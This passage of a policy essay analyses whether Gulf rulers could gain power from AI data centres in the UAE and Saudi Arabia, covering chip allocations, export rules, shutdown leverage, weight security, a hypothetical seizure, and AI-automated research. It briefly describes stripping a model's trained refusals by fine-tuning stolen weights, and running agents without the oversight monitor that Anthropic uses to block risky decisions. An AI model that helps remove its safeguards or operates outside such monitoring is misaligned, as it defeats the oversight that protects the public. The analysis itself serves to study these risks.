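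Humain covers more of the layers itself, but its control is less complete than its publicity suggests. EnterpriseAM reports that DataVolt will own and operate the Oxagon site where Nebius may rent space. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) reports that Humain has a $5 billion agreement with Amazon for an "AI Zone" that is to run on Amazon's platforms. Humain has the fullest control over Humain Cloud, whose next delivery of Nvidia systems comes to 14 MW.

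Both governments are also customers. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, Reuters reports. On 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with G42 and OpenAI. ADNOC will use OpenAI's Frontier platform to coordinate oil production and trading, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). So the UAE can simply buy much of the frontier AI it wants. Control over the data centres adds something only if a government wants to use AI in ways the seller would refuse, or wants to be sure the seller cannot cut it off.

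### The reported division of the chips

The usual figure for how the UAE and American companies would divide the chips dates from May 2025. An agency report in Malay Mail (2025) described a draft agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 20 per cent going to G42 and the rest to American companies with large AI operations, such as Microsoft and Oracle. The report's two sources were anonymous and said the draft could still change. A Bloomberg story in Fortune (2025), also based on unnamed sources, gave G42 the same share.

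G42's 20 per cent share of 500,000 chips a year would be 100,000. After three years, G42 would have 300,000 chips and the American companies 1.2 million. If G42's chips drew as much power as those in the GB300 systems chosen for Stargate UAE, 300,000 of them would need about 580 MW, more than four-fifths of the capacity Khazna expects to have running in late 2027. The sources thought the agreement might run to 2030, which would bring G42's total to 600,000 chips over six years.

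The 300,000 is best treated as a ceiling, because real deliveries are almost certainly far behind it. The first export licences covered only chips that American companies would run themselves, with none for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. G42 got its approval in November 2025. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived in the country, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE as nation commits* (2026). By then nearly half of the draft's three years had passed.

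The chips are also divided by buyer, and the buyer may not be the user. If G42 supplies the chips for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, a full year of its "Emirati" one-fifth share will go to OpenAI's work. G42 would still own the chips when the contract ended, and could then decline to renew it.

### Using the allotted share

G42 already controls the chips it owns and runs itself. Sheikh Tahnoun could use them for a government project, subject to whatever terms came with the chips, and there would be no American operator to refuse.

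The UAE government can also obtain advanced chips without going through G42, though this channel is less discussed. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued a final rule giving the UAE "enhanced favorable treatment". The rule lets Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a licence, according to the law firm Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). State-owned corporations and government contractors do not qualify as government agencies. Squire Patton Boggs, another law firm, also lists the armed forces among the approved recipients.

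This changes the argument more than the 20 per cent does. Aschenbrenner and Amodei worried about a government taking machines from a private owner, but the Emirati armed forces can now order the same kind of machine from the manufacturer, with American permission. A government that wants a few thousand chips for its own purposes therefore has no need to seize a data centre. The armed forces would still have to pay for the chips, wait for delivery and find a building with enough power. The purchase would not include frontier model weights, so they would have to run open-weight models, which anyone can download, or train or license something else.

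G42 and its cloud division, Core42, are also on the approved list, but only until April 2027. *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that to stay on it they must become American companies or obtain a renewal by then. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause and did not know what would satisfy it. If G42 incorporated in an American state with the same shareholders and chairman, the ruling family would keep its lawful access to the chips. If G42 sold a majority stake to an American company, which it has held exploratory talks about, the family would lose most of that access. It is also uncertain whether the 20 per cent survives in any form, since both law firms describe a rule that approves recipients by category.

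The Saudi state owns nearly all of Humain, so the whole company is in the same position as G42's one-fifth share. The number of chips involved is small so far. About 15,000 of the roughly 27,000 chips in Humain's October order would go into the block set aside for an American client, leaving about 12,000 for Humain and everyone else.

### Taxes, licences and orders

American companies will run most of the remaining chips, and the two governments have the same powers over those companies that any state has over businesses on its territory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list the main ones: taxing the operators, making them work with local partners, requiring them to keep certain data in the country, pressing them to share know-how, and inspecting the site. They add that a government finds it easier to bargain with a company that has already sunk money into the country than with one that serves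 it from abroad.

Microsoft says it had spent more than $4.6 billion on data centres in the UAE by the end of 2025 and planned to spend over $5.5 billion more by the end of 2029. It has almost 1,000 employees and related staff there. None of this is easy to move, and the staff are subject to Emirati law.

A government can put pressure on a company by delaying permits for new data centres, without interfering with those already running. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs a typical 100 MW data centre in the United States about $550 million over its lifetime. The figure for the Gulf would differ, but a ministry that delayed the permit for a company's next building could still cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. To get the permit, the company might make a smaller concession, such as giving a state customer priority or blocking a topic in a chatbot's answers. Outsiders would probably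 never hear of it, so this kind of bargaining seems much more likely than the use of military force.

A company that thought such a demand was unlawful would get little help from the courts in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. Large commercial contracts often send disputes to foreign arbitrators, who can award damages after a year or two but cannot make a ministry issue a permit.

American operators have some protection that local firms lack because they also answer to American law. US investigators with a warrant can reach an American company's data wherever it is stored. EnterpriseAM discusses this as a commercial problem for G42, which sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa on the promise that they keep legal and political control of their computing. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told the newsletter that American ownership would "fatally compromise"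 that offer. American law also gives an American operator a reason to refuse an Emirati order if obeying would break US export law and expose its executives to prosecution at home. The operator might then have to choose between the two governments, and a company with most of its business in America would most likely leave the UAE.

Microsoft and G42 also have a binding contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and checks on customers. Despite the name, the only parties are the two companies, which drew it up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. It gives Microsoft a claim against G42 if G42 breaches it, but it does not stop a ministry from issuing an order to either company.

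So local law can give a ruler influence over who gets served, on what terms and with what restrictions, but it is a poor way to obtain the model itself. A company can change a chatbot's settings for one country fairly easily, while handing over the model's weights would give away the product.

### Threatening to switch the machines off

A host can do harm by taking a data centre offline, even if it has no means of using the data centre itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this power to that of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and argue that even a single-digit share of world supply would probably be enough to "inflict real costs" if the holder could credibly threaten to take it offline.

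Either government could shut down a data centre by cutting its power. State companies supply the electricity, and backup generators would keep a site running for only hours or perhaps days. Cutting the power would leave the equipment intact, so the government could restore service after getting what it wanted.

In one respect, compute is a better source of leverage than oil. Importing countries keep oil reserves for emergencies, but the Carnegie paper notes that nobody can stockpile AI capabilities. A hospital that relies on a model needs chips running whenever it uses the model.

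Compute is much worse than oil in another respect. Oil left in the ground can be sold next year, but an unused hour of chip time is lost, and the chips keep ageing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 100 MW of Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity. At that rate, shutting down one gigawatt would lose nearly $2 billion in sales a month. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE and OpenAI rents them, much of the loss would fall on G42, because OpenAI would be very unlikely to keep paying rent for chips it couldn't use.

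Whether the threat frightens anyone depends on how fast the customers could go elsewhere, and they differ a lot:

- OpenAI has other data centres, and moving a model to one of them is not the difficulty. Patel and colleagues put the finished weights of an advanced model at only a few terabytes. A three-terabyte file takes about 40 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits per second, and OpenAI surely has copies in America already. What it would need is idle chips. If it had them, users might notice slower answers for a few hours. If it did not, it would have to ration its service or outbid other buyers.
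- A company that rents raw chips, as clients of Nebius or Core42 do, would have to find a new supplier, move its data and set up its software again. That could take days for a small firm and months for one that needs thousands of chips in one place.
- Some customers could not leave at all, because the law requires them to keep their data in the country or because they need very fast responses from a nearby site.

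The last group would complicate a shutdown because it consists largely of the ruler's own ministries and state companies. ADNOC is about to plan oil production with OpenAI's software, and OpenAI said in 2025 that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. If those services run from Abu Dhabi, a shutdown would hit the Emirati state first. Officials could try to spare local users only if they could keep part of the cluster running without help from the operator they were threatening.

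The closest thing to a test came in March 2026, when Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later. This is evidence that a region can take a long time to recover lost capacity. It is weaker evidence that customers would go without service for that long, since many may have moved elsewhere in the first week. A site that had only lost power would also recover much sooner than one hit by drones.

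The comparison with OPEC seems exaggerated at the world level. If the UAE and Saudi Arabia withheld their 1 to 3 per cent of world compute, the industry would replace it within weeks. Prices would rise for a while, because other customers have usually reserved new capacity in advance, but a rise of that size would give the two states little leverage.

The comparison works better for the Gulf's neighbours. OpenAI says Stargate UAE could serve users within 2,000 miles, and G42 wants governments in Africa and the Middle East as clients. A small country that ran its tax office and hospitals on Core42's machines would depend on them roughly as it would on electricity imported from a neighbour. If Abu Dhabi cut it off, the country could eventually find another supplier, but its services would be badly disrupted for a few months first, while Abu Dhabi would lose little. This would give Abu Dhabi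 leverage over the country, though on a far smaller scale than OPEC's.

### Where the companies keep their weights

A ruler who took control of a data centre would gain much more if it held a usable copy of a frontier model. In their main announcements about the Gulf, the companies have disclosed little about whether the data centres there will hold such copies.

Microsoft came closest in November 2025, when it wrote that it was using its chips in the UAE "to provide access to" advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. Chips have to hold a model's weights in memory to run it, so the statement, read literally, implies that copies of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are in the UAE, at least while they are running. But "provide access" could also describe a system that passes some requests to data centres abroad. If the literal reading is right, it is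 a little awkward for Amodei, because his company's models would be in the type of country he warned about two months later.

OpenAI did not mention weight storage or chip ownership when it announced Stargate UAE. It described a cluster that would provide AI capacity to as much as half the world's population, which sounds like inference, or running trained models for users. To run its models in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would need copies of their weights there. If it also trained models there, the site would at times hold versions it had not yet released.

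Emirati officials appear to expect AI models to be present in the UAE, since they talk about securing them. In a statement quoted by an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025), Al Otaiba said that the arrangement set a new "Gold Standard" for securing "AI models, chips, data and access".

A copy of a model's weights stored on site may still be useless to whoever seizes the building, because developers protect their weights heavily. Patel and colleagues write that the large American cloud companies treat weights as crown jewels, and argue that chips sent to the UAE need the same safeguards as chips in the United States. Those safeguards are mostly designed to stop outside thieves. A government that controls the building, the power supply and the police has more time and better access than any thief, and outsiders cannot judge how well the protections would hold against it. They would probably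 make success uncertain, but it would be unreasonable to assume that they would make it impossible.

### Seizure and the day after

How a seizure would work depends on who owns the chips. If G42 owns the machines at Stargate UAE as well as the building, Abu Dhabi would not have to confiscate anything there, because G42 could break its contract, shut OpenAI out and keep hardware it had paid for. Taking Microsoft's chips would mean openly expropriating an American company.

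Soldiers might already be at the sites before a seizure. Reuters reports that officials are considering air defences for the data centres because of the Iranian attacks, and Emirati forces would presumably operate those defences. But according to the same report, the Stargate site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which American forces use, so Washington would hear about a seizure very quickly.

What would likely happen next is inferred from the layers, not from any past case. In the first hours, the government would control the gates and the power supply. The operators abroad would stop sending work to the site, withdraw their remote services and try to make any model weights there unusable.

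The next morning the buildings, electricity and chips would all still be in place. Most of Khazna's technicians would turn up, since they work for an Emirati company, and they would keep the cooling running. ChatGPT and Microsoft's cloud would stop working immediately or soon after, because commercial services like these depend on accounts, software and support in other countries. Foreign engineers would stay at home or try to leave, and there are few of them even before any crisis. Microsoft, for example, has fewer than 100 engineers in the UAE. A government could detain them, but frightened engineers are unlikely to do careful work on complicated systems.

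The chips could come back into use over the following weeks or months, though some of the equipment might never work properly without its suppliers. Core42 already runs AI chips in the UAE, the United States and Africa, as Patel and colleagues describe, so G42 has staff who know how to manage a large cluster. They could install their own software and run open-weight models or G42's own. Humain would find this harder because it is younger and has less experience operating at scale, but it would have less to take over, since it already manages the chips in its own cloud.

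If the UAE builds a network of smaller sites instead of one campus, a ruler would also have to seize several at once to get the full benefit, because operators at any site he didn't seize would have warning and time to withdraw.

The ruler would also gain a frontier model only if there were a usable copy of its weights on site. If there were no weights there, or the operators had erased or locked them in time, he would have a large cluster and the same open models anyone can download. A usable copy would give him one version of one model, which he could run as often as he liked without the developer monitoring him or closing his account. He would get no updates after the seizure, so the model would fall behind newer ones.

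## What a gigawatt in a ruler's hands could run

A ruler who controls a data centre still needs a model and people who know how to run or improve it. He could try to run an existing frontier model, adapt one to his own purposes, or train a better one than anybody else has. Training a better one would be by far the hardest, and it is the only option that would put him ahead of the American companies.

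### Running, adapting and training

Besides the weights and the chips, running a large model takes engineers who can spread the work across thousands of machines. Cloud companies with no research staff run large open-weight models for customers every day. G42's cloud division already manages big clusters, so a lack of skill probably wouldn't stop Abu Dhabi from doing the same.

Adapting a model means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of data, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. This can teach the model better Arabic or a company's jargon. It can also remove the refusals that the developer trained in, but a ruler would need the model's weights to do that, because the developer is unlikely to help. Abu Dhabi has some experience with specialised models. Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel* reports that the state oil company has a tool called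 ENERGYai, which runs on a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) trained on more than 50 years of company data.

A finished Stargate UAE would have enough computing power to train a frontier model quickly. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, its leading model of 2025. If each H100-equivalent manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could repeat that run in about 57 days, and the full gigawatt in about a week.

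However, the final run is only a small part of the work, because researchers first run many experiments to find out what to train and how. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. At that ratio, a project on the scale of Grok 4 would occupy the first 200 MW for about 19 months and the full gigawatt for about ten weeks.

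The computing used in training runs has also grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to another estimate in the same paper. If that continued until early 2028, the earliest likely date for the full gigawatt, the final training run for a leading model would use 32 to 56 times as much computing as Grok 4's. It would occupy the whole site for seven to thirteen months, not counting experiments. A gigawatt is enough to attempt a serious model, but it would leave little room for mistakes.

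### Five million workers, or half a million

Warnings about AI in the wrong hands often describe a data centre as a workforce, and a short formula gives its size:

parallel workers = chips × output per chip × utilisation ÷ output per worker

Output here is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Take 500,000 chips that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, keep them busy half the time, and let each worker use 50 tokens a second:

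500,000 × 1,000 × 0.5 ÷ 50 = 5,000,000

Only the number of chips has a firm basis, since a gigawatt powers roughly 500,000 current-generation chips. The other inputs are illustrative. Output per chip varies enormously with the size of the model, the length of the text it keeps in memory and the number of users sharing the machine. If the model is ten times slower, at 100 tokens a second per chip, the gigawatt supports 500,000 AI workers instead of five million. More capable models tend to be slower, so a ruler would often have to choose between having more workers and having better ones.

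| Chips | Workers at 1,000 tokens a second per chip | Workers at 100 tokens a second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (Humain's first Blackwell delivery) | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| 103,000 (first 200 MW of Stargate UAE) | about 1 million | about 100,000 |
| 500,000 (one gigawatt) | 5 million | 500,000 |

Published speeds are easily mistaken for output per chip. AAP's press release *MBZUAI and G42 Launch K2 Think* projected 2,000 tokens a second for an Emirati model on chips from the American company Cerebras. That appears to be how fast one answer arrives, so it belongs under output per worker. If every worker ran at that speed and the chips' total output stayed the same, the gigawatt would support 125,000 workers instead of five million, each 40 times faster.

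Producing tokens is much easier than producing competent work, though. If a model cannot do a job, five million copies of it cannot do it either, and they tend to make the same mistakes. Even a capable model needs access to files and tools, a clear task and somebody to check the result. At Anthropic, human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By Amdahl's law, if machines do 80 per cent of a job instantly and people still do the other 20 per cent at the old speed, the whole job goes only five times faster, however many machines there are.

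For comparison with the five million, Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. At the rates assumed above, that many agents would need 3,000 chips, or 30,000 with the slower model. Stargate UAE's first phase could therefore support as many agents as one of the world's leading AI companies uses for much of its internal work. Either Anthropic has found no use for millions more, or it has better uses for the chips.

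Those agents also need watching. Anthropic's online monitor analysed about a billion of their decisions from August and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. If five million agents behaved the same way, the monitor would have to block about 3.5 million decisions a month. A ruler who had seized the machines would have to build his own monitor or run the agents without one.

A huge number of mediocre workers is most useful for tasks that split into small pieces and tolerate some errors, such as translating documents or sorting messages. These tasks matter a good deal to a government, as the next section explains. The headline figure is much less informative about tasks such as designing a weapon or a better AI model, where a few hard steps limit progress.

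### Models made in the Gulf

Both states have their own models. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre, makes Falcon. G42 and its partners developed Jais for Arabic and English, and Humain has ALLaM. These models are mostly built for Arabic or for low running costs, and none competes with the leading American models.

K2 Think is the most ambitious Emirati attempt at a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering. G42, Cerebras and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) released its second version in January 2026. MBZUAI (2026) calls the model "fully sovereign", although Cerebras, an American company, supplied hardware for it. The test results do not support the university's description of the base model as "fully frontier-class".

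The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one intelligence index, gives K2 Think V2 a score of 11 (Artificial Analysis, *K2 Think V2*). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded index scores of 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 51 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its index, so the 11 and the 60 may be on slightly different scales, but a revision is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

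K2 Think does better against models of similar size and openness. Micah Hill-Smith, the co-founder of Artificial Analysis, called it the most intelligent model "at this level of openness" in the Financial Times' *UAE launches ‘sovereign’ open AI model to counter Chinese rivals*. The same article puts its training cost at a fraction of what the leading American companies spend. It is also small, with 70 billion parameters compared with around a trillion for some Chinese models. Because Abu Dhabi achieved the score of 11 with modest resources, the score is weak evidence of what it could do with a gigawatt. K2 Think does show that the UAE has a team that can train a large model from start to finish, which few countries outside the United States and China have.

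### Downloading a model or buying access

The rulers do not need a home-grown model if they can download a better one. According to Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

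Open models lag by more than four months on some abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities (finding and exploiting software flaws) and about seven months on a test of following IKEA furniture assembly. Developers can tune a model to do well on published tests, so the true overall gap may also be larger than four months.

A ruler who took a copy of the best closed model would have an advantage over everybody using free models, but if the lag stayed the same, a free model would match it in about four months, or about seven for cyber work. After that, the stolen copy would give him nothing he could not download. The critics can argue from the same figures that if near-frontier weights are free, chips are the scarce resource, and whoever controls a gigawatt can run a good model at enormous scale without stealing anything.

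Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek make most of the strongest free models and could stop releasing them. Alibaba, another Chinese developer, already sells access to its Qwen3-Max model without publishing the weights. Four months is also a long time if AI progress speeds up sharply, as Aschenbrenner expected.

Buying access gives the rulers the newest models without any lag. Abu Dhabi bodies signed four agreements with OpenAI, according to The National's *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (2026). Under one, ADNOC will use OpenAI's GPT models on machines in the UAE. The emirate's government is converting regulations into a form that AI systems can read, starting with food imports. Mubadala will use OpenAI's technology to analyse investments, and a five-year agreement covers wider use in government, business and education.

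ADNOC is a serious customer that has already given ChatGPT to more than 40,000 employees. Gulf News reports that the company expects the new system to prepare complex oilfield plans in hours instead of months. Human experts are to oversee the important decisions.

As a customer, the state gets updates and technical support but not the model's weights, and OpenAI can end the service. The rulers therefore have the least control over the best model available to them. They have the most control over open-weight models, which are the weakest of their options. An open-weight model is still a reasonable fallback, because a four-month-old model would be good enough for much government work.

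### Whether hosted compute can advance the frontier

Amodei writes that running frontier AI in large data centres "does not confer the ability to push the frontier". The main support for this is that talent, data and research experience are elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing past models went on researchers' pay. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

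Epoch's model data also suggest that chips alone don't put a developer ahead. By its rough estimates, xAI used about seven and a half times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later. Yet Grok 4 scored 147 on the index and GPT-5 150. Six months after that, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached 148 with roughly one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's computing. The margins of error on these scores overlap, and the two American compute figures are little better than guesses, but such large differences in computing still suggest that method matters a great deal.

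Methods also go out of date. By one estimate, the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year as researchers find better algorithms. A ruler cut off from that research would have to triple his computing every year to keep up. He could hire his own researchers, and money can build a competitive team quickly, as it did at xAI, which was founded only in 2023. But xAI hired in the United States, where most of the people it wanted already lived. Few of them would move to Abu Dhabi to work on a cluster that its ruler had just seized.

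The argument against Amodei's claim is that AI systems may eventually replace the missing researchers. A copy of the weights and a large cluster might then be enough to make the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the trend leads to this, "given enough compute", but that the company is not there yet and the outcome is not inevitable.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On Anthropic's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy), "leads" is level 4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, where the AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction. Raj notes that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

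This is a company's report on its own product, and the rise within six months is more impressive than the 26 per cent. Doing a quarter of the work may contribute less than a quarter of the improvement in a new model, because the hardest decisions may lie in the remainder. Even in the 26 per cent, an Anthropic employee sets the task and supervises. A ruler who had only the weights would lack these people, so the figure is weak evidence that he could do the same.

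Cunningham and colleagues ask a question closer to the ruler's position, namely whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no additional people or chips. In their model it can if three numbers multiply to more than one:

return to research × effect of abler AI on research × effect of better algorithms on ability > 1

They set the first number at about 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 on their scale, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to Epoch's index. For the product to exceed one, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. The economists estimate the real effect at around 9 per cent, based on AI engineers' reports of their own speed. That makes the product about 0.6, so progress would continue without new people or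 chips, but slow down.

This result is fragile. If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, the highest estimate the paper lists, instead of threefold, and everything else is unchanged, the first number roughly doubles and the product rises to about 1.2, past the threshold. But research effort may now be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would lower the product. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The paper calls its calibration tentative and finds that the 9 per cent has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), a research group that measures AI abilities, two of the paper's nine authors add that the evidence for bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

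Even so, a ruler would probably do worse than the average in their model. The 9 per cent reflects how much AI speeds up experienced engineers, and he would have few of them. His agents would also find some improvements much easier to make than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham, 2026), by the same lead author, argues that agents may do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, because testing an idea takes little compute. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, is harder to improve because it takes a lot of compute to find out whether a change will work at full scale. Some easy gains also run out quickly. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its speed. A seized cluster would therefore probably first produce a version of its existing model that was better organised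 and cheaper to run.

Amodei's claim looks right for 2026, but by his own forecast it may soon stop being true. In January 2026 he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from the point where one generation autonomously builds the next. That would be in 2027 or early 2028, close to the earliest likely date for Stargate UAE, the largest Gulf site, to reach its full gigawatt. If he is right about the timing, a country with the chips and a copy of the weights might by then be able to develop models without many researchers.

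A ruler could develop a better model without pushing the frontier. The American developer would have the same model, the researchers who built it and many more chips. If OpenAI keeps growing at its recent rate, it will have about 17 GW by the end of 2027, 17 times as much as a ruler with one gigawatt. His private model would most likely improve but fall further behind the frontier, and he might do better by downloading an open one.

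That could change if the leading companies slowed down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that both Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI have called for a slower pace. If American companies held back for a year while AI research was becoming largely automated, a government outside the agreement with their model weights and a gigawatt of its own would have a much better chance of catching up.

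## What frontier AI could change for a hereditary ruler

A ruler who wants to monitor his subjects or rely on fewer soldiers can manage with a model that is several months old, although he would need a better model than OpenAI's to beat that company. The third premise, that control of compute brings power, could therefore be true even if a ruler's private model kept falling behind. Whether it is true depends on what limits these rulers today and whether AI would weaken those limits.

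### The people a ruler depends on

An absolute monarch has no parliament to worry about, but he still needs soldiers, officials and workers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Officials can stall or leak documents, and skilled workers can emigrate or ask for rights in return for what they produce. The argument that AI would free him from these people has five steps:

1. The ruler needs work that only people can do.
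2. Those people can withhold it, so he avoids treating them too badly.
3. AI systems become able to do the work at a price he can afford.
4. He replaces enough people that the rest can't stop him by refusing.
5. He can then do things that his old army or civil service would have resisted.

The fourth step doesn't require him to replace everybody. A few loyal units with automated weapons might be enough to defeat a much larger force that had changed sides.

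Amodei argues that conscience limits how inhumane people will be, and that a government that relied on AI would not face this limit. He fears a drone army with so few "fingers on the button" that a handful of people could use it without anyone else's cooperation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think advanced AI could also loosen two other limits on autocrats. A growing economy needs skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and an effective army can become a rival centre of power.

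*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen without anyone plotting it. Governments would adopt AI because it cost less than staff and because rival states were adopting it. Tax revenue, policing and the law would come to depend less on ordinary people. The paper cites South Korea and Taiwan as countries where autocratic governments had to invest in schooling and the rule of law, which helped bring democracy after two generations. A ruler whose economy ran on machines would have less reason to make that investment.

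In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine go further, arguing that states and companies that earn their money from AI will lose the incentive to invest in people at all. One reader objected that the scenario seems to assume AI progress will stop after AI can do every job but before it becomes dangerous. That objection is reasonable for a forecast about the whole economy, but weaker for the case of a ruler who only wants to replace his guards.

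All of this is prediction, because no government can yet run its army and police without large numbers of people. The closest precedent is oil, which has let some governments raise a great deal of money while needing little from their people.

### What oil income has already done

Political scientists call a country that lives largely on payments from abroad a rentier state. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the concept to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He was interested in payments that foreigners make directly to a government, above all for oil, which a country can produce almost separately from the rest of its economy. A government with this income can expand without taxing its citizens. Mahdavy thought this made it more independent of them and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers summed up the theory as "no representation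 without taxation", reversing an old slogan.

There are three main explanations for how oil might hold back democracy. Low taxes and generous benefits may reduce demand for democracy, oil money may pay for stronger security forces, or a country may grow rich without the education and specialised work that tend to make people want a say in government. The warnings about AI are closest to the second and third explanations.

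The statistics at first seemed to support the theory. Across 113 states between 1971 and 1997, oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East. Ross's *Politics of the resource curse* finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A country that relies on oil may differ from its neighbours in other lasting ways, and those differences could explain both the reliance and the dictatorship. They therefore followed each country over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and did not find that resource wealth systematically made countries more authoritarian. Andersen and Ross replied that the long period hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Once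 governments captured that profit, oil did hinder democracy.

Smith and Waldner argue that the political curse, if there is one, is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Indonesia and Mexico were major oil producers and long-standing dictatorships, yet both democratised at the end of the last century. Smith and Waldner also suspect that the evidence from the peninsula is misleading, because the small Gulf states survived as separate countries partly thanks to oil. After correcting for that, they find no evidence of a curse.

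The UAE and Saudi Arabia are in the region where the theory fits best, though perhaps for reasons other than oil. Their rulers already have an income that doesn't depend on taxpayers, which is what the critics fear AI will give them. Oil provided about 60 per cent of the Saudi government's revenue in 2024. Both countries introduced a sales tax in 2018, and Saudi Arabia tripled its rate to 15 per cent in 2020. Neither government gave taxpayers any more say in return. This is evidence against the slogan, and it also suggests that these rulers would lose few constraints if AI replaced the taxpayers.

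Compute could eventually become a second source of rent. At the rate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for new chips, the full 5 GW campus would generate sales of nearly $120 billion a year. But much of that would go on replacing chips, and American operators would take a large part of the rest. The UAE would be a bit like an oil state before the 1970s, when foreign companies took most of the profit from the oil in its territory.

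Rulers with oil money still fear revolt. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by how seriously each ruler feared an uprising, because a frightened ruler has a reason to share the money.

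During the Arab uprisings of 2011, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. He also sent troops into Bahrain to support its monarchy, and the UAE sent police. Oil revenue already lets Gulf rulers rely little on taxes, so AI would probably change little there, but these responses suggest that oil has not removed the threat of revolt. If AI surveillance made an uprising very unlikely, a Gulf ruler would lose one of his few remaining reasons to spend money on his people.

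### Foreign workers, guards and relatives

Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the UAE's population and about 42 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, according to the kingdom's 2022 census. They have no vote, they cannot legally strike, and the state can deport them. Replacing them with AI would therefore relieve a ruler of very little political pressure. Many citizens work for the state, which pays them partly to keep them loyal, so a ruler who automated their jobs to save money might lose support.

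The security forces are a more serious limit. The UAE has only about a million citizens, so it introduced military service for men in 2014 and has hired foreign officers and soldiers. Saudi Arabia has a National Guard, recruited largely from tribes loyal to the royal family, that is separate from the regular army, and each force can check the other. Keeping two forces makes a coup harder but is expensive. Autonomous weapons could reduce both states' need for people, and a Saudi king might feel safe with one force instead of two.

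One Emirati case shows how a hired specialist can refuse. In 2019 Reuters described Project Raven, in which former American intelligence staff helped the UAE hack the phones of dissidents, journalists and foreign officials. Lori Stroud, one of the former intelligence staff, objected when she found that the targets included Americans. She lost her place on the project and later told reporters about it. An AI system trained to obey would have been less likely to object to the work or expose it.

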